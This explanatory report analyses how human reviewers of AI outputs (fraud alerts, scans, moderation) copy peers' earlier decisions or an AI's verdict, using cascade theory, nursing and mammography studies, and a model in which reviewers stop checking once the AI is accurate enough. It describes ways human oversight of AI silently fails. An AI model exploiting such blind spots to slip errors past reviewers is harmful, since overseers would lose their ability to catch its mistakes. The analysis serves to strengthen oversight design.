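# Information cascades when human overseers see how peers handled similar AI outputs

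## Independent review of AI outputs and what changes when reviewers see earlier decisions

In human review of AI outputs, a person accepts, rejects or corrects what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. Banks use it for fraud alerts, hospitals for scans, and online platforms for posts that may break their rules. Colleagues have usually handled similar outputs before, and review software often shows the reviewer what they decided, in a display called peer history. Peer history can help a reviewer decide well, but it can also lead reviewers to copy one another, in which case several sign-offs may rest on one person's look at the evidence.

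At a hypothetical bank, an AI system screens outgoing payments. It flags a transfer of £8,200 to an account the customer has never paid before and labels it "likely fraud". A reviewer opens the alert and sees the amount, the customer's recent payments and the system's score. She can confirm the flag, which blocks the payment, or dismiss it. The screen also shows, next to the buttons, that analysts confirmed 9 of the last 10 similar alerts. The customer is actually paying a builder, but knowing how her colleagues decided may lead the reviewer to confirm the flag even if she first thought the payment was legitimate.

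### Four forms of peer history

The bank's line of text summarizes peer history as a count. Reviewers can also see this history as a colleague's verdict on the same item, verdicts on similar items, or a recommendation from a model trained on past verdicts.

Reviewers are most directly exposed to an earlier decision when they see a verdict on the same item. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for tests. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) report in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* that the software's blind mode replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", and that otherwise the second reader can see it. The second reader worked blind for about a third of the 1.1 million women in their data.

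Some security tools search past cases and show reviewers the verdicts on incidents similar to a new one. The usefulness of these verdicts depends on what counts as similar, because an earlier verdict may have been right for the earlier item but wrong for this one. People also rely on earlier decisions they remember. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse explained why she saw no need to repeat the whole check on a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

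A summary count leaves out the reviewers' reasons and the order in which they decided. "Nine of ten confirmed" could mean that nine people each studied the evidence, or that one person did and eight followed that person's decision.

When a reviewer sees the output of a model trained on past verdicts, she doesn't see the colleagues who made them. The output looks like a machine's opinion, although it is based on people's earlier decisions. If those people were copying each other, the model was trained on copied decisions. A reviewer who finds that the model and her colleagues agree may think she has two sources when she has one.

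### Why organisations pay for a second reviewer

A second reviewer is expensive and mostly agrees with the first, but can catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 wrong outputs and each of two reviewers misses 20% of them. One reviewer alone misses 200. If the two err independently, the second also misses 20% of those 200, so 40 errors, or 4% of the original 1,000, get past both.

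If the second reviewer copies the first on half of the items and judges the other half independently, the pair misses 100 of the 500 copied items, as one reviewer would, and 20 (4%) of the other 500. The total is 120, or 12%. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors and the second copies the first on a share *c* of the items, both miss a share *cm* + (1 − *c*)*m*².

So copying on half the items triples the number of errors that get through. The second reviewer still misses 20% overall, because her miss rate on the copied items is the first reviewer's, also 20%. A manager who scores reviewers one at a time would therefore not notice the copying.

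Reviews are independent here when one reviewer's error on an item does not make another reviewer's error on it more likely. Keeping reviewers apart does not guarantee independence, because some errors are hard for everybody to catch. Suppose half of the AI's errors are easy ones that each reviewer misses 5% of the time, and half are hard ones that each misses 35% of the time. Each reviewer misses 20% of the errors on average, but two reviewers who never see each other's work will both miss 6.25%. A joint miss rate above the 4% expected under independence (20% of 20%) therefore does not prove that reviewers copied each other.

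*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a series of 99,013 screening mammograms in which single reading found 616 breast cancers. A second reader who could not see the first reader's decision recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 were false alarms. Similarly, a second reviewer of AI outputs whose objection alone can stop an output will catch more errors but also hold up more outputs that were fine.

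Hospitals also require two nurses to check many medicines, but the second check is often a formality. Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 medications to children. Nurses almost always made the required double-check, which took an average of 6.4 minutes, but rarely made it independently. Much more often the check was "primed", meaning that the second nurse had some cue to the expected answer. Primed checks were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing errors or their severity. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, point out that a signature is a poor guide to whether a check was independent or primed.

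Independent review does not always improve error detection either. In a randomised simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), independent double-checks helped experienced nurses detect errors but did not help nurses early in their careers. Its summary also identifies the risk of social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when someone else shares the job. The nursing studies involve no AI, but they show that two checks can easily be no more effective than one.

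Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, an organisation will not be allowed to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. The requirement is among the rules that apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026). The word "separately" seems to require independent review, but the article has no rule on whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

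### Herding, information cascades and automation bias

A reviewer's private judgement is what she would conclude from the item alone, before seeing colleagues' decisions or the AI's verdict. Suppose the bank reviewer privately judges the payment to be genuine but confirms the fraud flag anyway, and the customer's builder goes unpaid. Her decision has at least three possible explanations.

A reviewer may be herding, which means moving her decision towards what others decided, for whatever reason. One common reason is self-protection, known as reputational herding, because being wrong alone is worse for her reputation than being wrong with others. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) quotes a security analyst who said that you are safe if at least one colleague has done something similar with the AI, because "it distributes the risk". A reviewer who thinks this way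 may block a payment that she still believes is genuine.

The reviewer may instead be part of an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, used the term for situations in which a person does best to follow those who decided earlier, regardless of his or her own information. Here the reviewer reasons that the combined evidence of several careful colleagues outweighs her own impression and that she is probably mistaken. Her deference is reasonable, but it misleads later reviewers, who see one more confirmation and cannot tell that it contains no new evidence. The formal model assumes that everyone faces the same question, so it fits repeated verdicts on one payment best. Verdicts on ten other payments are relevant to this one only to the extent that the payments are alike.

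The reviewer may have accepted the "likely fraud" label because of automation bias rather than her colleagues' decisions. Automation bias is deference to a machine's output, which the AI Act describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on it. In that case, she would have accepted the label even with no peer history on the screen.

On these definitions, a cascade is a kind of herding in which following others is the rational response to what their decisions reveal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, prefer the term "information cascade" because "herding" has several meanings in economics. Other writers use "herd" simply for a run of identical actions. In that sense a cascade always produces a herd, as *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (2010) sets out, but a herd can form without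 a cascade, because people may all choose the same action while their choices still add information. A list of decisions isn't enough to tell the two apart, so Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, had to ask their subjects what they believed as well as observe what they chose.

The bank's log records "flag confirmed" whether the reviewer has automation bias, is in a cascade, or fears standing out. Only changing what the reviewer sees can distinguish these explanations. If the bank removes the peer history, a reviewer with automation bias still confirms the flag, while one who was following colleagues may not. If the bank keeps the history but adds that eight of the nine earlier analysts merely followed the first, a reviewer in a cascade has good reason to return to her own judgement, because the evidence she deferred to is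 only one person's opinion. A reviewer who fears standing out has no such reason, because the number of colleagues who confirmed the flag hasn't changed.

When every reviewer sees the same AI verdict, matching decisions may reflect separate assessments of the evidence or, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, repeated dependence on that single prediction. Scientific peer review may face the same problem. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) raises the possibility that AI suggestions will make referees' opinions more alike even when humans remain in charge, but leaves the question to user studies.

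### What peer history is for

Organisations have good reasons to show reviewers earlier decisions, including fairness between similar cases. If a bank blocks only one of two near-identical payments, it has treated one of the customers badly. Earlier decisions are the right guide when reviewers need to work out what a rule means, such as how much evidence justifies a block. They are a much worse guide to whether a particular payment is fraudulent, but reviewers usually see the same display for both questions.

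Peer history also contains information that the AI lacks. Ehsan and colleagues showed 29 people who use or build AI systems a mock-up of a sales tool and asked them to set a price for a client. The AI recommended $100 and gave its reasons. The screen then showed how many teammates had received such a recommendation and how many had sold at that price, followed by three colleagues' decisions with names, dates, outcomes and comments. One comment came from a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer, which a pricing model would be unlikely to know. Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80.

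The prices also bunched together, with their standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. Either useful learning or copying could explain these changes, and there was no comparison group or correct price to show which it was. Ehsan and colleagues present the study as a first exploration of the design.

The interviewees also saw practical uses for seeing colleagues' decisions. One said that new security analysts escalate everything because they are afraid, and that a record of how experienced colleagues handled alerts would help train them. Another said that team members already message each other to ask what they did with the AI's alerts, so a display would partly speed up an existing habit. Several said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI would make it easier to do so themselves. This last use is important because it means peer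 history can reduce automation bias as well as add to herding. The same interviewees worried about groupthink and deferring to senior names.

### What a study has to measure

The effect of seeing peer history can be measured by comparing reviewers who see it with reviewers who do not, working on the same items. If the display makes people copy, those who see earlier decisions should agree with them more often. Cooper and colleagues' data contain a comparison of this sort. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the estimated probability that the second reader also recalled her was 74.7% with the first decision visible and 69.8% with it hidden. But nobody assigned readers to the two conditions at random, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind. First readers made their decisions before the second readers did, so they cannot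 have been reacting to them, and the blinded and unblinded screening differed in other ways as well. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which random assignment would remove.

More agreement is not bad in itself, since the earlier decisions may have been right. A study also needs to know the true answer for each item, and it has to report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI outputs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe appropriate reliance as intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting an AI that is working well, and one overall score can hide a failure at the first of these. Suppose an AI is right on 900 items out of 1,000, and peer history simply makes reviewers readier to accept whatever it proposes:

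| | Without peer history | With peer history |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI outputs accepted (of 900) | 765 | 855 |
| Wrong AI outputs rejected (of 100) | 80 | 70 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 845 | 925 |
| AI errors missed | 20 | 30 |

The hypothetical reviewers in the table go from 84.5% to 92.5% correct, but they also miss 50% more AI errors. For an organisation that employs them to catch those errors, they are a worse safeguard despite their higher overall accuracy.

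To help identify the cause, researchers can also have reviewers record a private judgement before anything else appears, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction. Planting known errors in the queue helps too, because it gives a catch rate without waiting for real failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, proposes both measures as routine indicators of whether human review is working. It adds that an operator "is not reviewing" if they never override a machine that is known to make errors.

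Few studies of AI oversight come close to comparing independent review with review in which earlier decisions are visible. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work in the field either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is limited to concepts and frameworks. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from studies of whether people copy others in settings without AI.

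## The theory of information cascades

In 1992, economists working independently showed that people who reason correctly and want only to be right can end up repeating the first few decisions indefinitely, even when those decisions are wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) presented one version of this result in their cascade model, and Banerjee (1992) presented the other in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. Both are mathematical results that follow from certain assumptions, and only experiments can show whether real people behave that way.

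### How two decisions start a cascade

Suppose several reviewers at the bank examine the same flagged payment, one after another. Before anyone looks at it, the payment is equally likely to be fraudulent or genuine. Each reviewer studies the evidence and reaches a private judgement (economists call it a signal), which is right with probability *q*. The reviewers make their mistakes independently. Each one then confirms or dismisses the flag, and later reviewers see that decision but not the judgement behind it. All of them know *q*, and each wants only to get her own decision right.

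The reviewers combine evidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. If *q* = 0.7, one judgement of "fraud" moves the odds of fraud from 1:1 to 7:3, which is a probability of 70%. A second independent judgement of "fraud" multiplies the odds by 7/3, giving 49:9, or 84.5%. A judgement of "genuine" multiplies the odds by 3/7, so it cancels one judgement of "fraud". The probability of fraud therefore depends only on *d*, the number of "fraud" judgements minus the number of "genuine" ones, and equals *q*ᵈ/(*q*ᵈ + (1 − *q*)ᵈ).

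The first reviewer has only her own judgement, so she follows it, and her decision reveals it to everyone else. If the second reviewer reaches the opposite judgement, the two cancel and he gives each a 50% chance of being right. We assume that a tied reviewer follows his own judgement, as Bikhchandani and colleagues do in their 2021 survey of the field. The second decision therefore reveals a private judgement too.

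Suppose the first two reviewers confirmed the flag and the third privately thinks the payment is genuine. She has two judgements for fraud and one against, which makes fraud 70% likely, so she confirms. She would also have confirmed if she had suspected fraud, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from her decision. He faces the same two informative decisions that she did and reasons the same way, as does everyone after him.

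If the first two reviewers disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one verdict leads by two. Until then, each successive pair of reviewers agrees with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 58% here, so a cascade takes about 3.4 decisions to start on average. The chance that none has started after ten decisions is 1.3%.

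The cascade settles on the right verdict with probability *q*²/(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), or about 84.5%. This probability doesn't change as more people join, but it does depend on the rule for ties. In the original 1992 model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people toss a coin when the evidence is tied, which makes the second decision less informative and lowers the probability to about 75%.

The order in which people decide can matter more than the evidence they hold between them. Banerjee illustrates this with 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine of them then receive private information favouring B, but the one person whose information favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's information cancels the first person's, so she relies on the initial odds and also goes to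 A. She would have gone there whatever her information was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 eat at A, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better.

### What individuals gain and the group loses

Peer history makes each reviewer in the model more accurate, or at least no less accurate. It also makes a group of reviewers less accurate than it could have been. At *q* = 0.7 the figures are:

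| | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 70% |
| Third reviewer, who sees earlier decisions | 78% |
| Eleventh reviewer, who sees earlier decisions | 84% |
| Majority of 11 reviewers who see earlier decisions | 84% |
| Majority of 11 independent reviewers | 92% |

When eleven people see one another's decisions, their majority vote is no more accurate than the eleventh person's decision, because by then almost everyone is repeating the same early verdict. The bank's error rate would be 16%, compared with 8% if the eleven reviews were independent. Scoring reviewers one at a time would again fail to reveal the problem, because the display makes most of them more accurate.

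Banerjee calls the cause a "herd externality", meaning the harm that a person who joins the herd does to those who come later. No one in the line has a reason to take that harm into account.

The loss is especially clear when every reviewer must approve an AI system's proposed action. The 1992 paper describes the reverse case. A journal referee who learns that another journal rejected a manuscript has reason to lean towards rejection, and because an acceptance ends the process, only rejections can cascade. When approval must be unanimous, a rejection ends the process, so only approvals can cascade. Suppose an action is harmful, five reviewers must approve it, and each is 70% accurate. If harmful and harmless actions are equally common and the reviewers work independently, all five miss the harm 0.24% of the time. If they see earlier approvals, the last three follow the first two and add no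 protection, so the harmful action gets through 9% of the time. However, the panel that sees earlier approvals would block fewer harmless actions, 51% compared with 83% for the independent panel.

Most double review involves only two people, and in the basic model the second of two equally accurate reviewers has no reason to copy the first. If second reviewers do copy in practice, it may be because the first reviewer is more accurate. In the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, even a slight advantage makes everyone else defer at once. If the first reviewer is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, all the reviewers end up right 71% of the time, well below the 84.5% that a cascade among equals reaches. The survey mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which keeps junior judges from deferring to senior ones.

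Effort is another possible reason, because examining an alert takes time, which the basic model ignores. When Bikhchandani and colleagues add even a little effort to the model, the second reviewer doesn't examine the alert, because her own judgement could at most tie with the first reviewer's. Later reviewers don't examine it either, so every decision rests on the first review, with an accuracy of 70%.

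Copying can even make people less accurate than they would be working alone if they see earlier decisions imperfectly. Suppose 5% of earlier verdicts are recorded incorrectly. A reviewer who copies a recorded verdict is right 68% of the time, compared with 70% if she looks for herself. She may still prefer to copy if saving the effort matters more to her than the two percentage points of accuracy.

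### What weakens or prevents a cascade

A cascade among reviewers who are 70% accurate lasts only because none of them sees decisive evidence. The informative decisions behind it give odds of 49:9 in its favor, so a reviewer whose own evidence is more than 84.5% reliable should overrule them. A reviewer who phoned the customer and heard about the builder might have such evidence.

Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that the long-run outcome depends on whether private signals are bounded. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that signals are unbounded if there is always some chance of evidence strong enough to outweigh any run of earlier decisions. People eventually settle on the right answer if their signals are unbounded, but may settle permanently on the wrong one if they are bounded. A screen that gives every reviewer the same few fields puts a low limit on what any of them can learn, and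 letting reviewers phone customers raises that limit.

The theorem is less reassuring for an actual review queue, which might have only three reviewers. The first reviewer with decisive evidence could be the thousandth in line, and under some conditions the expected wait for a lasting correct verdict is infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues also note that no data could distinguish a case where decisive evidence is very rare from one where it never appears.

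Later reviewers have good reason to take notice when someone breaks a long run of identical decisions. If reviewers differ in accuracy and each knows only their own, the person who breaks the run probably has strong evidence. Callander and Hörner showed in 2009 that someone who sees only how many people chose each option should sometimes side with the minority, because a lone dissenter may be a well-informed latecomer.

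Cascades also depend on people giving coarse answers. Reviewers could enter a probability of fraud instead of confirming or dismissing the flag. After two judgements of "fraud", the third reviewer would then enter 93% if she agreed and 70% if she privately thought the payment was genuine. Both figures favour a block, but the fourth reviewer could work out the third's private judgement from the figure she entered. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that when every small change in belief changes what people do, no cascade starts and the group approaches the truth.

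However, the scale has to be fine enough to separate the beliefs people are likely to hold. In one of the survey's examples, people choose a number between 0 and 3/4, so everyone who is more than 75% sure gives the same answer and cascades can form again. A risk rating of low, medium or high would have a similar defect. Adding a single option can even make matters worse if people settle on it early, as they might with an "escalate" button. Banerjee's main model offers a continuous range of options and still produces herding, because only the exactly right option earns anything. He argues that herding depends on whether a person's choice reveals all the information that went into it.

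A wrong cascade can still form when reviewers are able to ask colleagues for their reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that if it takes a little time to ask the previous reviewer what she really thought, people eventually stop asking and copy her decision.

Feedback about outcomes can correct a cascade if the popular decision produces it. The survey describes a model by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer in which everyone sees how each earlier choice turned out. Option A yields either 1 or −1, and option B either 2 or −2. If A turns out to yield 1 and B looks unpromising at the start, people may choose A forever and never discover that B would have yielded 2. Fraud review has a similar gap. When reviewers release a fraudulent payment, the victim is likely to report it, but when they block a genuine one, the bank finds out only if the customer complains and someone investigates. Feedback would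 therefore correct a habit of releasing payments more reliably than a habit of blocking them.

New public evidence is the most effective remedy in the model. Suppose that after a thousand confirmations the bank tells all reviewers one new fact that points towards "genuine" and is as reliable as a single reviewer's judgement. The lead falls from two to one, so the next reviewer who privately thinks the payment is genuine faces a tie and follows her own judgement. The thousand confirmations don't prevent this, because only the first few contained information. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for people who are 75% accurate and toss a coin when tied. By the thousandth person, the chance of being in the right cascade was 81% with no public evidence, 86% with an average of one public item per thousand decisions, and 98% with an average of ten.

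Even a suspicion that the facts have changed can break a cascade. In another of their examples, there is a 10% chance that the truth is redrawn at random after 100 decisions, and so a 5% chance that it changes. Because of that possibility, the 101st person relies on her own judgement, and the group reverses its verdict a little over 9% of the time. An update to the AI system might have this effect on reviewers who know about it.

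Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that public evidence arriving before the first decision can leave some people worse off, because early decisions then reveal less private information. An AI verdict that every reviewer sees from the start is evidence of this kind, and the next section adds it to the model.

### Copying to protect a reputation

These results all assume that a reviewer gains only by being right. Banerjee considers what happens if the first person to find the right answer earns a larger reward than those who follow. People then rely on their own information for longer, but they still follow a big enough crowd unless the extra reward is large. A bank that paid a bonus for catching errors that earlier reviewers had missed could expect a similar partial improvement.

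Rewards can also push people towards the crowd. In Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model, a manager may imitate the previous manager to look capable. Banerjee attributes the problem to incentives, since these managers earn rewards for convincing a superior that they are right. Some managers receive useful information and others worthless information, and none can tell which kind they have.

Agreement can improve a reputation if capable people tend to notice the same things while less capable people make scattered mistakes. A supervisor who sees two reviewers disagree has reason to suspect that one of them is bad at the job, but if both make the same mistake, the case may just have been misleading. The second reviewer therefore risks her reputation by dissenting, even when she thinks the first is wrong. The security analyst's remark about distributing the risk, quoted in the previous section,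 reflects this calculation.

Banerjee notes that reputational herding can happen with only two people, whereas in his own model two people do as well as the circumstances allow. Reputational herding is therefore a better candidate than the basic cascade for explaining why a second reviewer copies a first. It is also harder to break than a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that conformity grows firmer as more people join when it rests on penalties for deviating. Both motives can operate in the same workplace, and *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003) includes them in a single taxonomy of why investors, firms and analysts act alike.

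### Counting copied decisions as independent

The cascade model assumes reviewers know that most of the decisions they see are copies, but real reviewers may not know this. Suppose nine of ten colleagues confirmed the flag on this same payment. Under the model's rules, this can happen only if one of the first two reviewers dismissed the flag, the next two both confirmed it, and the remaining six followed. Only the first four used their own judgement. Among them, confirmations outnumbered dismissals by two, so the probability of fraud is 84.5%. A reviewer who treats all ten decisions as independent would count a lead of eight and estimate the probability at 99.9%.

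Eyster and Rabin built a model around this mistake in 2010. As Bikhchandani and colleagues describe it, each person believes that everyone before her relied only on private information. People in the model can express their beliefs as finely as they like, which would normally prevent a cascade, but they still give far too much weight to the earliest opinions and become highly confident in mistaken beliefs.

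The table applies the same assumption to five reviewers, each 70% accurate, who enter a probability of fraud. The first two privately judge the payment fraudulent, and the next three privately judge it genuine.

| Reviewer | Private judgement | Probability of fraud she enters | What the evidence so far supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | Fraud | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | Genuine | 84% | 70% |
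| 4 | Genuine | 97% | 50% |
| 5 | Genuine | 99.9% | 30% |

The third reviewer mistakenly counts the first reviewer's evidence twice, because the second reviewer's 84% already includes it. The fourth reviewer counts it four times. By the fifth review, most of the private judgements favour "genuine", yet the displayed probability of fraud is close to 100%.

This mistake removes the main reassurance of the cascade model, which is that cascades break easily. People who understand how little information a cascade contains will abandon it when new evidence appears, but people who believe they have eight separate judgements will hardly react to one contrary fact. The survey also covers a 2016 model by Bohren, in which some people see earlier decisions and others do not. If people greatly underestimate how many of their predecessors were copying, they can become certain of the wrong answer. If they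 greatly overestimate it, they never settle, because they dismiss even a long run of agreement as imitation. Moderate errors in either direction do no lasting harm.

A bias towards one's own opinion has the opposite effect. If the first ten reviewers all overrate their own accuracy, each follows her own judgement and so reveals it, which gives later reviewers ten independent opinions to draw on. The overconfident reviewers may be less accurate individually but still help their colleagues.

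### Similar cases and the theory of precedent

Overseers often see how peers handled similar items rather than the same item, as with the bank's ten earlier alerts. The closest theory comes from the study of courts, because judges often consult rulings in comparable cases that they have no duty to follow.

Daughety and Reinganum modelled this in 1999. In the summary by Bikhchandani and colleagues, appeal courts of equal rank rule in turn on a set of related cases. Each court has private information, and the model assumes that one ruling is correct for every case. The cases are therefore interchangeable, so cascades form much as they do for one payment, often on the wrong ruling. Even with unbounded signals, a long line of courts will probably imitate one another extensively.

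A mistaken precedent can last a long time, even though a little new public evidence could overturn it. The US Supreme Court could supply that evidence, but it must wait for an appeal, and it rarely reviews questions on which the lower courts agree. Similarly, a bank that audited only the alerts its reviewers had disagreed about would miss errors on which they had agreed. *Careerist Judges* models a judge who sees non-binding decisions in similar cases and considers how her own ruling affects the chance of an appeal. In that model, the losing side appeals if it thinks a reversal is likely. A reversal may seem less likely when the ruling matches several earlier ones, so the loser may not bring the appeal that would have exposed a shared error.

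Talley, also writing in 1999, doubted that such cascades are common. He argued that a judge would follow earlier rulings "notwithstanding the facts of the case before her" only under highly restrictive conditions, partly because judges write opinions. An opinion explains which facts decided the case, so a later judge can check whether hers has the same ones. A reviewer who sees only "Nine of ten confirmed" can't make that comparison. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Should Avoid Herd Mentality and a Default to Precedent* uses dog bites to show why the facts matter, since one spaniel owner's victory in court does not mean that every spaniel owner should win.

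The basic model can be used to calculate how similar two cases must be before copying makes sense. Suppose two independent reviewers confirmed fraud on an earlier payment, and *r* is the probability that the present payment has the same true answer. A reviewer who privately thinks the present payment is genuine, and who is 70% accurate, should defer to the earlier verdicts only if *r* is above about 79%. If *r* is below 70%, she should trust her own judgement even if she knows for certain that the earlier payment was fraudulent.

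Colleagues' verdicts on many different payments also indicate how common fraud is among alerts of a certain type. If nine in ten such alerts are fraudulent, a reviewer who privately thinks the next one is genuine should still put the probability of fraud at 79%. She can rely on the rate in her colleagues' verdicts only if they examined the alerts. If they confirmed each alert because they had seen the previous ones confirmed, the displayed fraud rate would climb towards 100% whatever the true rate was.

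Copying between similar cases can also turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Suppose each payment in a chain has a 90% chance of having the same true answer as the one before, independently at each step. The first verdict is certainly right, and every later reviewer copies the verdict on the previous payment. The copied verdict is right 90% of the time after one step, 76% after three, and 66% after five, which is worse than a reviewer would do alone. Each reviewer sees a close match with a settled case but cannot see how many times the verdict has been copied.

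A reviewer who knew the length of the chain would stop copying at the right moment. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the equivalent result when the truth changes over time. If the changes are not too frequent, cascades still form, but the old decisions become outdated and someone eventually relies on her own judgement again. Visible differences between cases can protect reviewers in the same way. This protection is weakest where one answer covers every case, as when reviewers must decide what a rule means, because an early misreading can then spread to every case the rule governs.

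## The theory when every reviewer also sees the same AI prediction

Reviewers in the basic cascade model have only their own judgement and their colleagues' decisions. People who review AI outputs also all see the same AI verdict. In August 2026, Lu and colleagues added this shared signal to the model. They had social media in mind, where readers decide whether a news story is true after seeing an AI credibility label and earlier readers' judgements. The same mathematics applies to bank analysts who examine a flagged payment one after another, as long as they meet the model's assumptions.

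### How the AI verdict enters the calculation

The model keeps the earlier assumptions and adds one number, *α*, the probability that the AI's verdict is right. Everyone knows both *α* and *q*, the accuracy of a private judgement, and the AI's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors.

It's convenient to measure evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add up instead of multiplying. A verdict that is right with probability *p* contributes L(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with a plus sign if it points to fraud and a minus sign if it points to a genuine payment. For reviewer *i*, the log-odds of fraud are:

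ℓᵢ = ℓ₀ ± L(*α*) + (ψ₁ + … + ψᵢ₋₁) ± L(*q*)

She confirms the flag if the total is above zero. The starting log-odds, ℓ₀, are zero when fraud and genuine payments are equally common. The next term is the AI's verdict, which counts once however many people see it. Each ψ is what she can learn from one earlier reviewer's decision, which is plus or minus L(*q*) if the decision revealed his private judgement and zero if he would have decided the same way either way. The last term is her own private judgement.

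Dividing L(*α*) by L(*q*) gives the number of private judgements that the AI's prediction is worth. If reviewers are 70% accurate, a 60%-accurate AI is worth about half a judgement, an 85%-accurate AI about two, and a 95%-accurate AI about three and a half.

### The threshold at which reviewers stop adding evidence

Suppose the AI labels a payment as fraud and the first reviewer privately thinks it is genuine. If the AI is more accurate than she is, her total, L(*α*) − L(*q*), is positive and she confirms the flag. She would also have confirmed it if she had suspected fraud, so the second reviewer learns nothing from her decision. He is therefore in the same position and also confirms the flag, as does everyone after him. Ten reviewers may confirm the flag, but all their decisions are based only on the AI's label.

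Lu and colleagues call the comparison between *α* and *q* the Gateway. In their version, a tied reviewer sides with the public evidence, so every reviewer follows the AI's prediction once *α* reaches *q*. If tied reviewers follow their own judgement, as the previous section assumed, *α* has to be slightly higher than *q*.

In the basic model the first reviewer always uses her own judgement, so at least one person's look at the evidence counts. Above the threshold, every reviewer follows the AI instead of her own judgement. Hiding colleagues' decisions doesn't help, because each reviewer would follow the AI without seeing them. If examining a payment takes any effort, even the first reviewer has no reason to do it, since nothing she is likely to find would change her decision.

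### What happens below the threshold

An AI that is less accurate than the reviewers can't outweigh a private judgement, but it can break a tie between two. Suppose again that it labels a payment as fraud. If the first reviewer agrees, her decision and the AI's label together outweigh any one person's doubts, and a cascade of confirmations begins with the second reviewer. If she disagrees, the second reviewer follows his own judgement. A second dismissal starts a cascade of dismissals, while a confirmation cancels hers and leaves the third reviewer in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore requires a lead of one private judgement if it agrees with the AI and two if it disagrees.

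Let *u* be the probability that the group ends up agreeing with the AI when the AI is right. The first reviewer agrees with probability *q*, and the group then ends up agreeing too. If the first reviewer disagrees, the second restores the starting position with probability *q*. So *u* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*qu*, which gives *u* = *q*/(1 − *q* + *q*²). At *q* = 0.7 this is 88.6%. When the AI is wrong, the same reasoning gives a probability of *q*²/(1 − *q* + *q*²), or 62.0%, that the group corrects it.

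On average, only 1.6 private judgements enter the record when the AI is right and 2.2 when it is wrong, compared with 3.4 when there is no AI. Early disagreement is a sign that the AI may be mistaken, but this sign disappears above the threshold because nobody disagrees.

In this model, the second reviewer also has a reason to copy the first, which was not the case in the basic model. Without an AI, the judgments of two equally accurate reviewers who disagree carry equal weight, but if the AI's prediction matches the first reviewer's judgment, the second should defer. The table shows how often an AI error gets past two reviewers who are each 70% accurate.

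| | Second reviewer sees only the AI's verdict | Second reviewer also sees the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI less accurate than the reviewers | 9% | 30% |
| AI more accurate than the reviewers | 100% | 100% |

With a weak AI, showing the second reviewer the first reviewer's decision more than triples the number of AI errors that get through, and hiding that decision prevents the increase. With a strong AI, a second review achieves nothing even if the first decision is hidden, unless both reviewers commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's prediction.

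### Why a more accurate AI can make the group less accurate

Below the threshold, the 88.6% and 62.0% figures don't depend on the AI's accuracy, because its verdict can only break a tie, whether it is worth a tenth of a judgement or nine tenths. Greater accuracy only makes the AI right more often. At the threshold both figures change abruptly, because the reviewers then keep every right verdict and correct no wrong ones.

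| AI accuracy | Right AI verdicts kept | Wrong AI verdicts corrected | Group right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88.6% | 62.0% | 78.0% |
| 69% | 88.6% | 62.0% | 80.4% |
| 71% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| 85% | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| 95% | 100% | 0% | 95% |

Improving the AI from 69% to 71% lowers the group's accuracy by more than nine percentage points. Each reviewer is still more likely to be right if they follow the 71%-accurate AI rather than their own 70%-accurate private judgement, so the loss is another example of Banerjee's herd externality.

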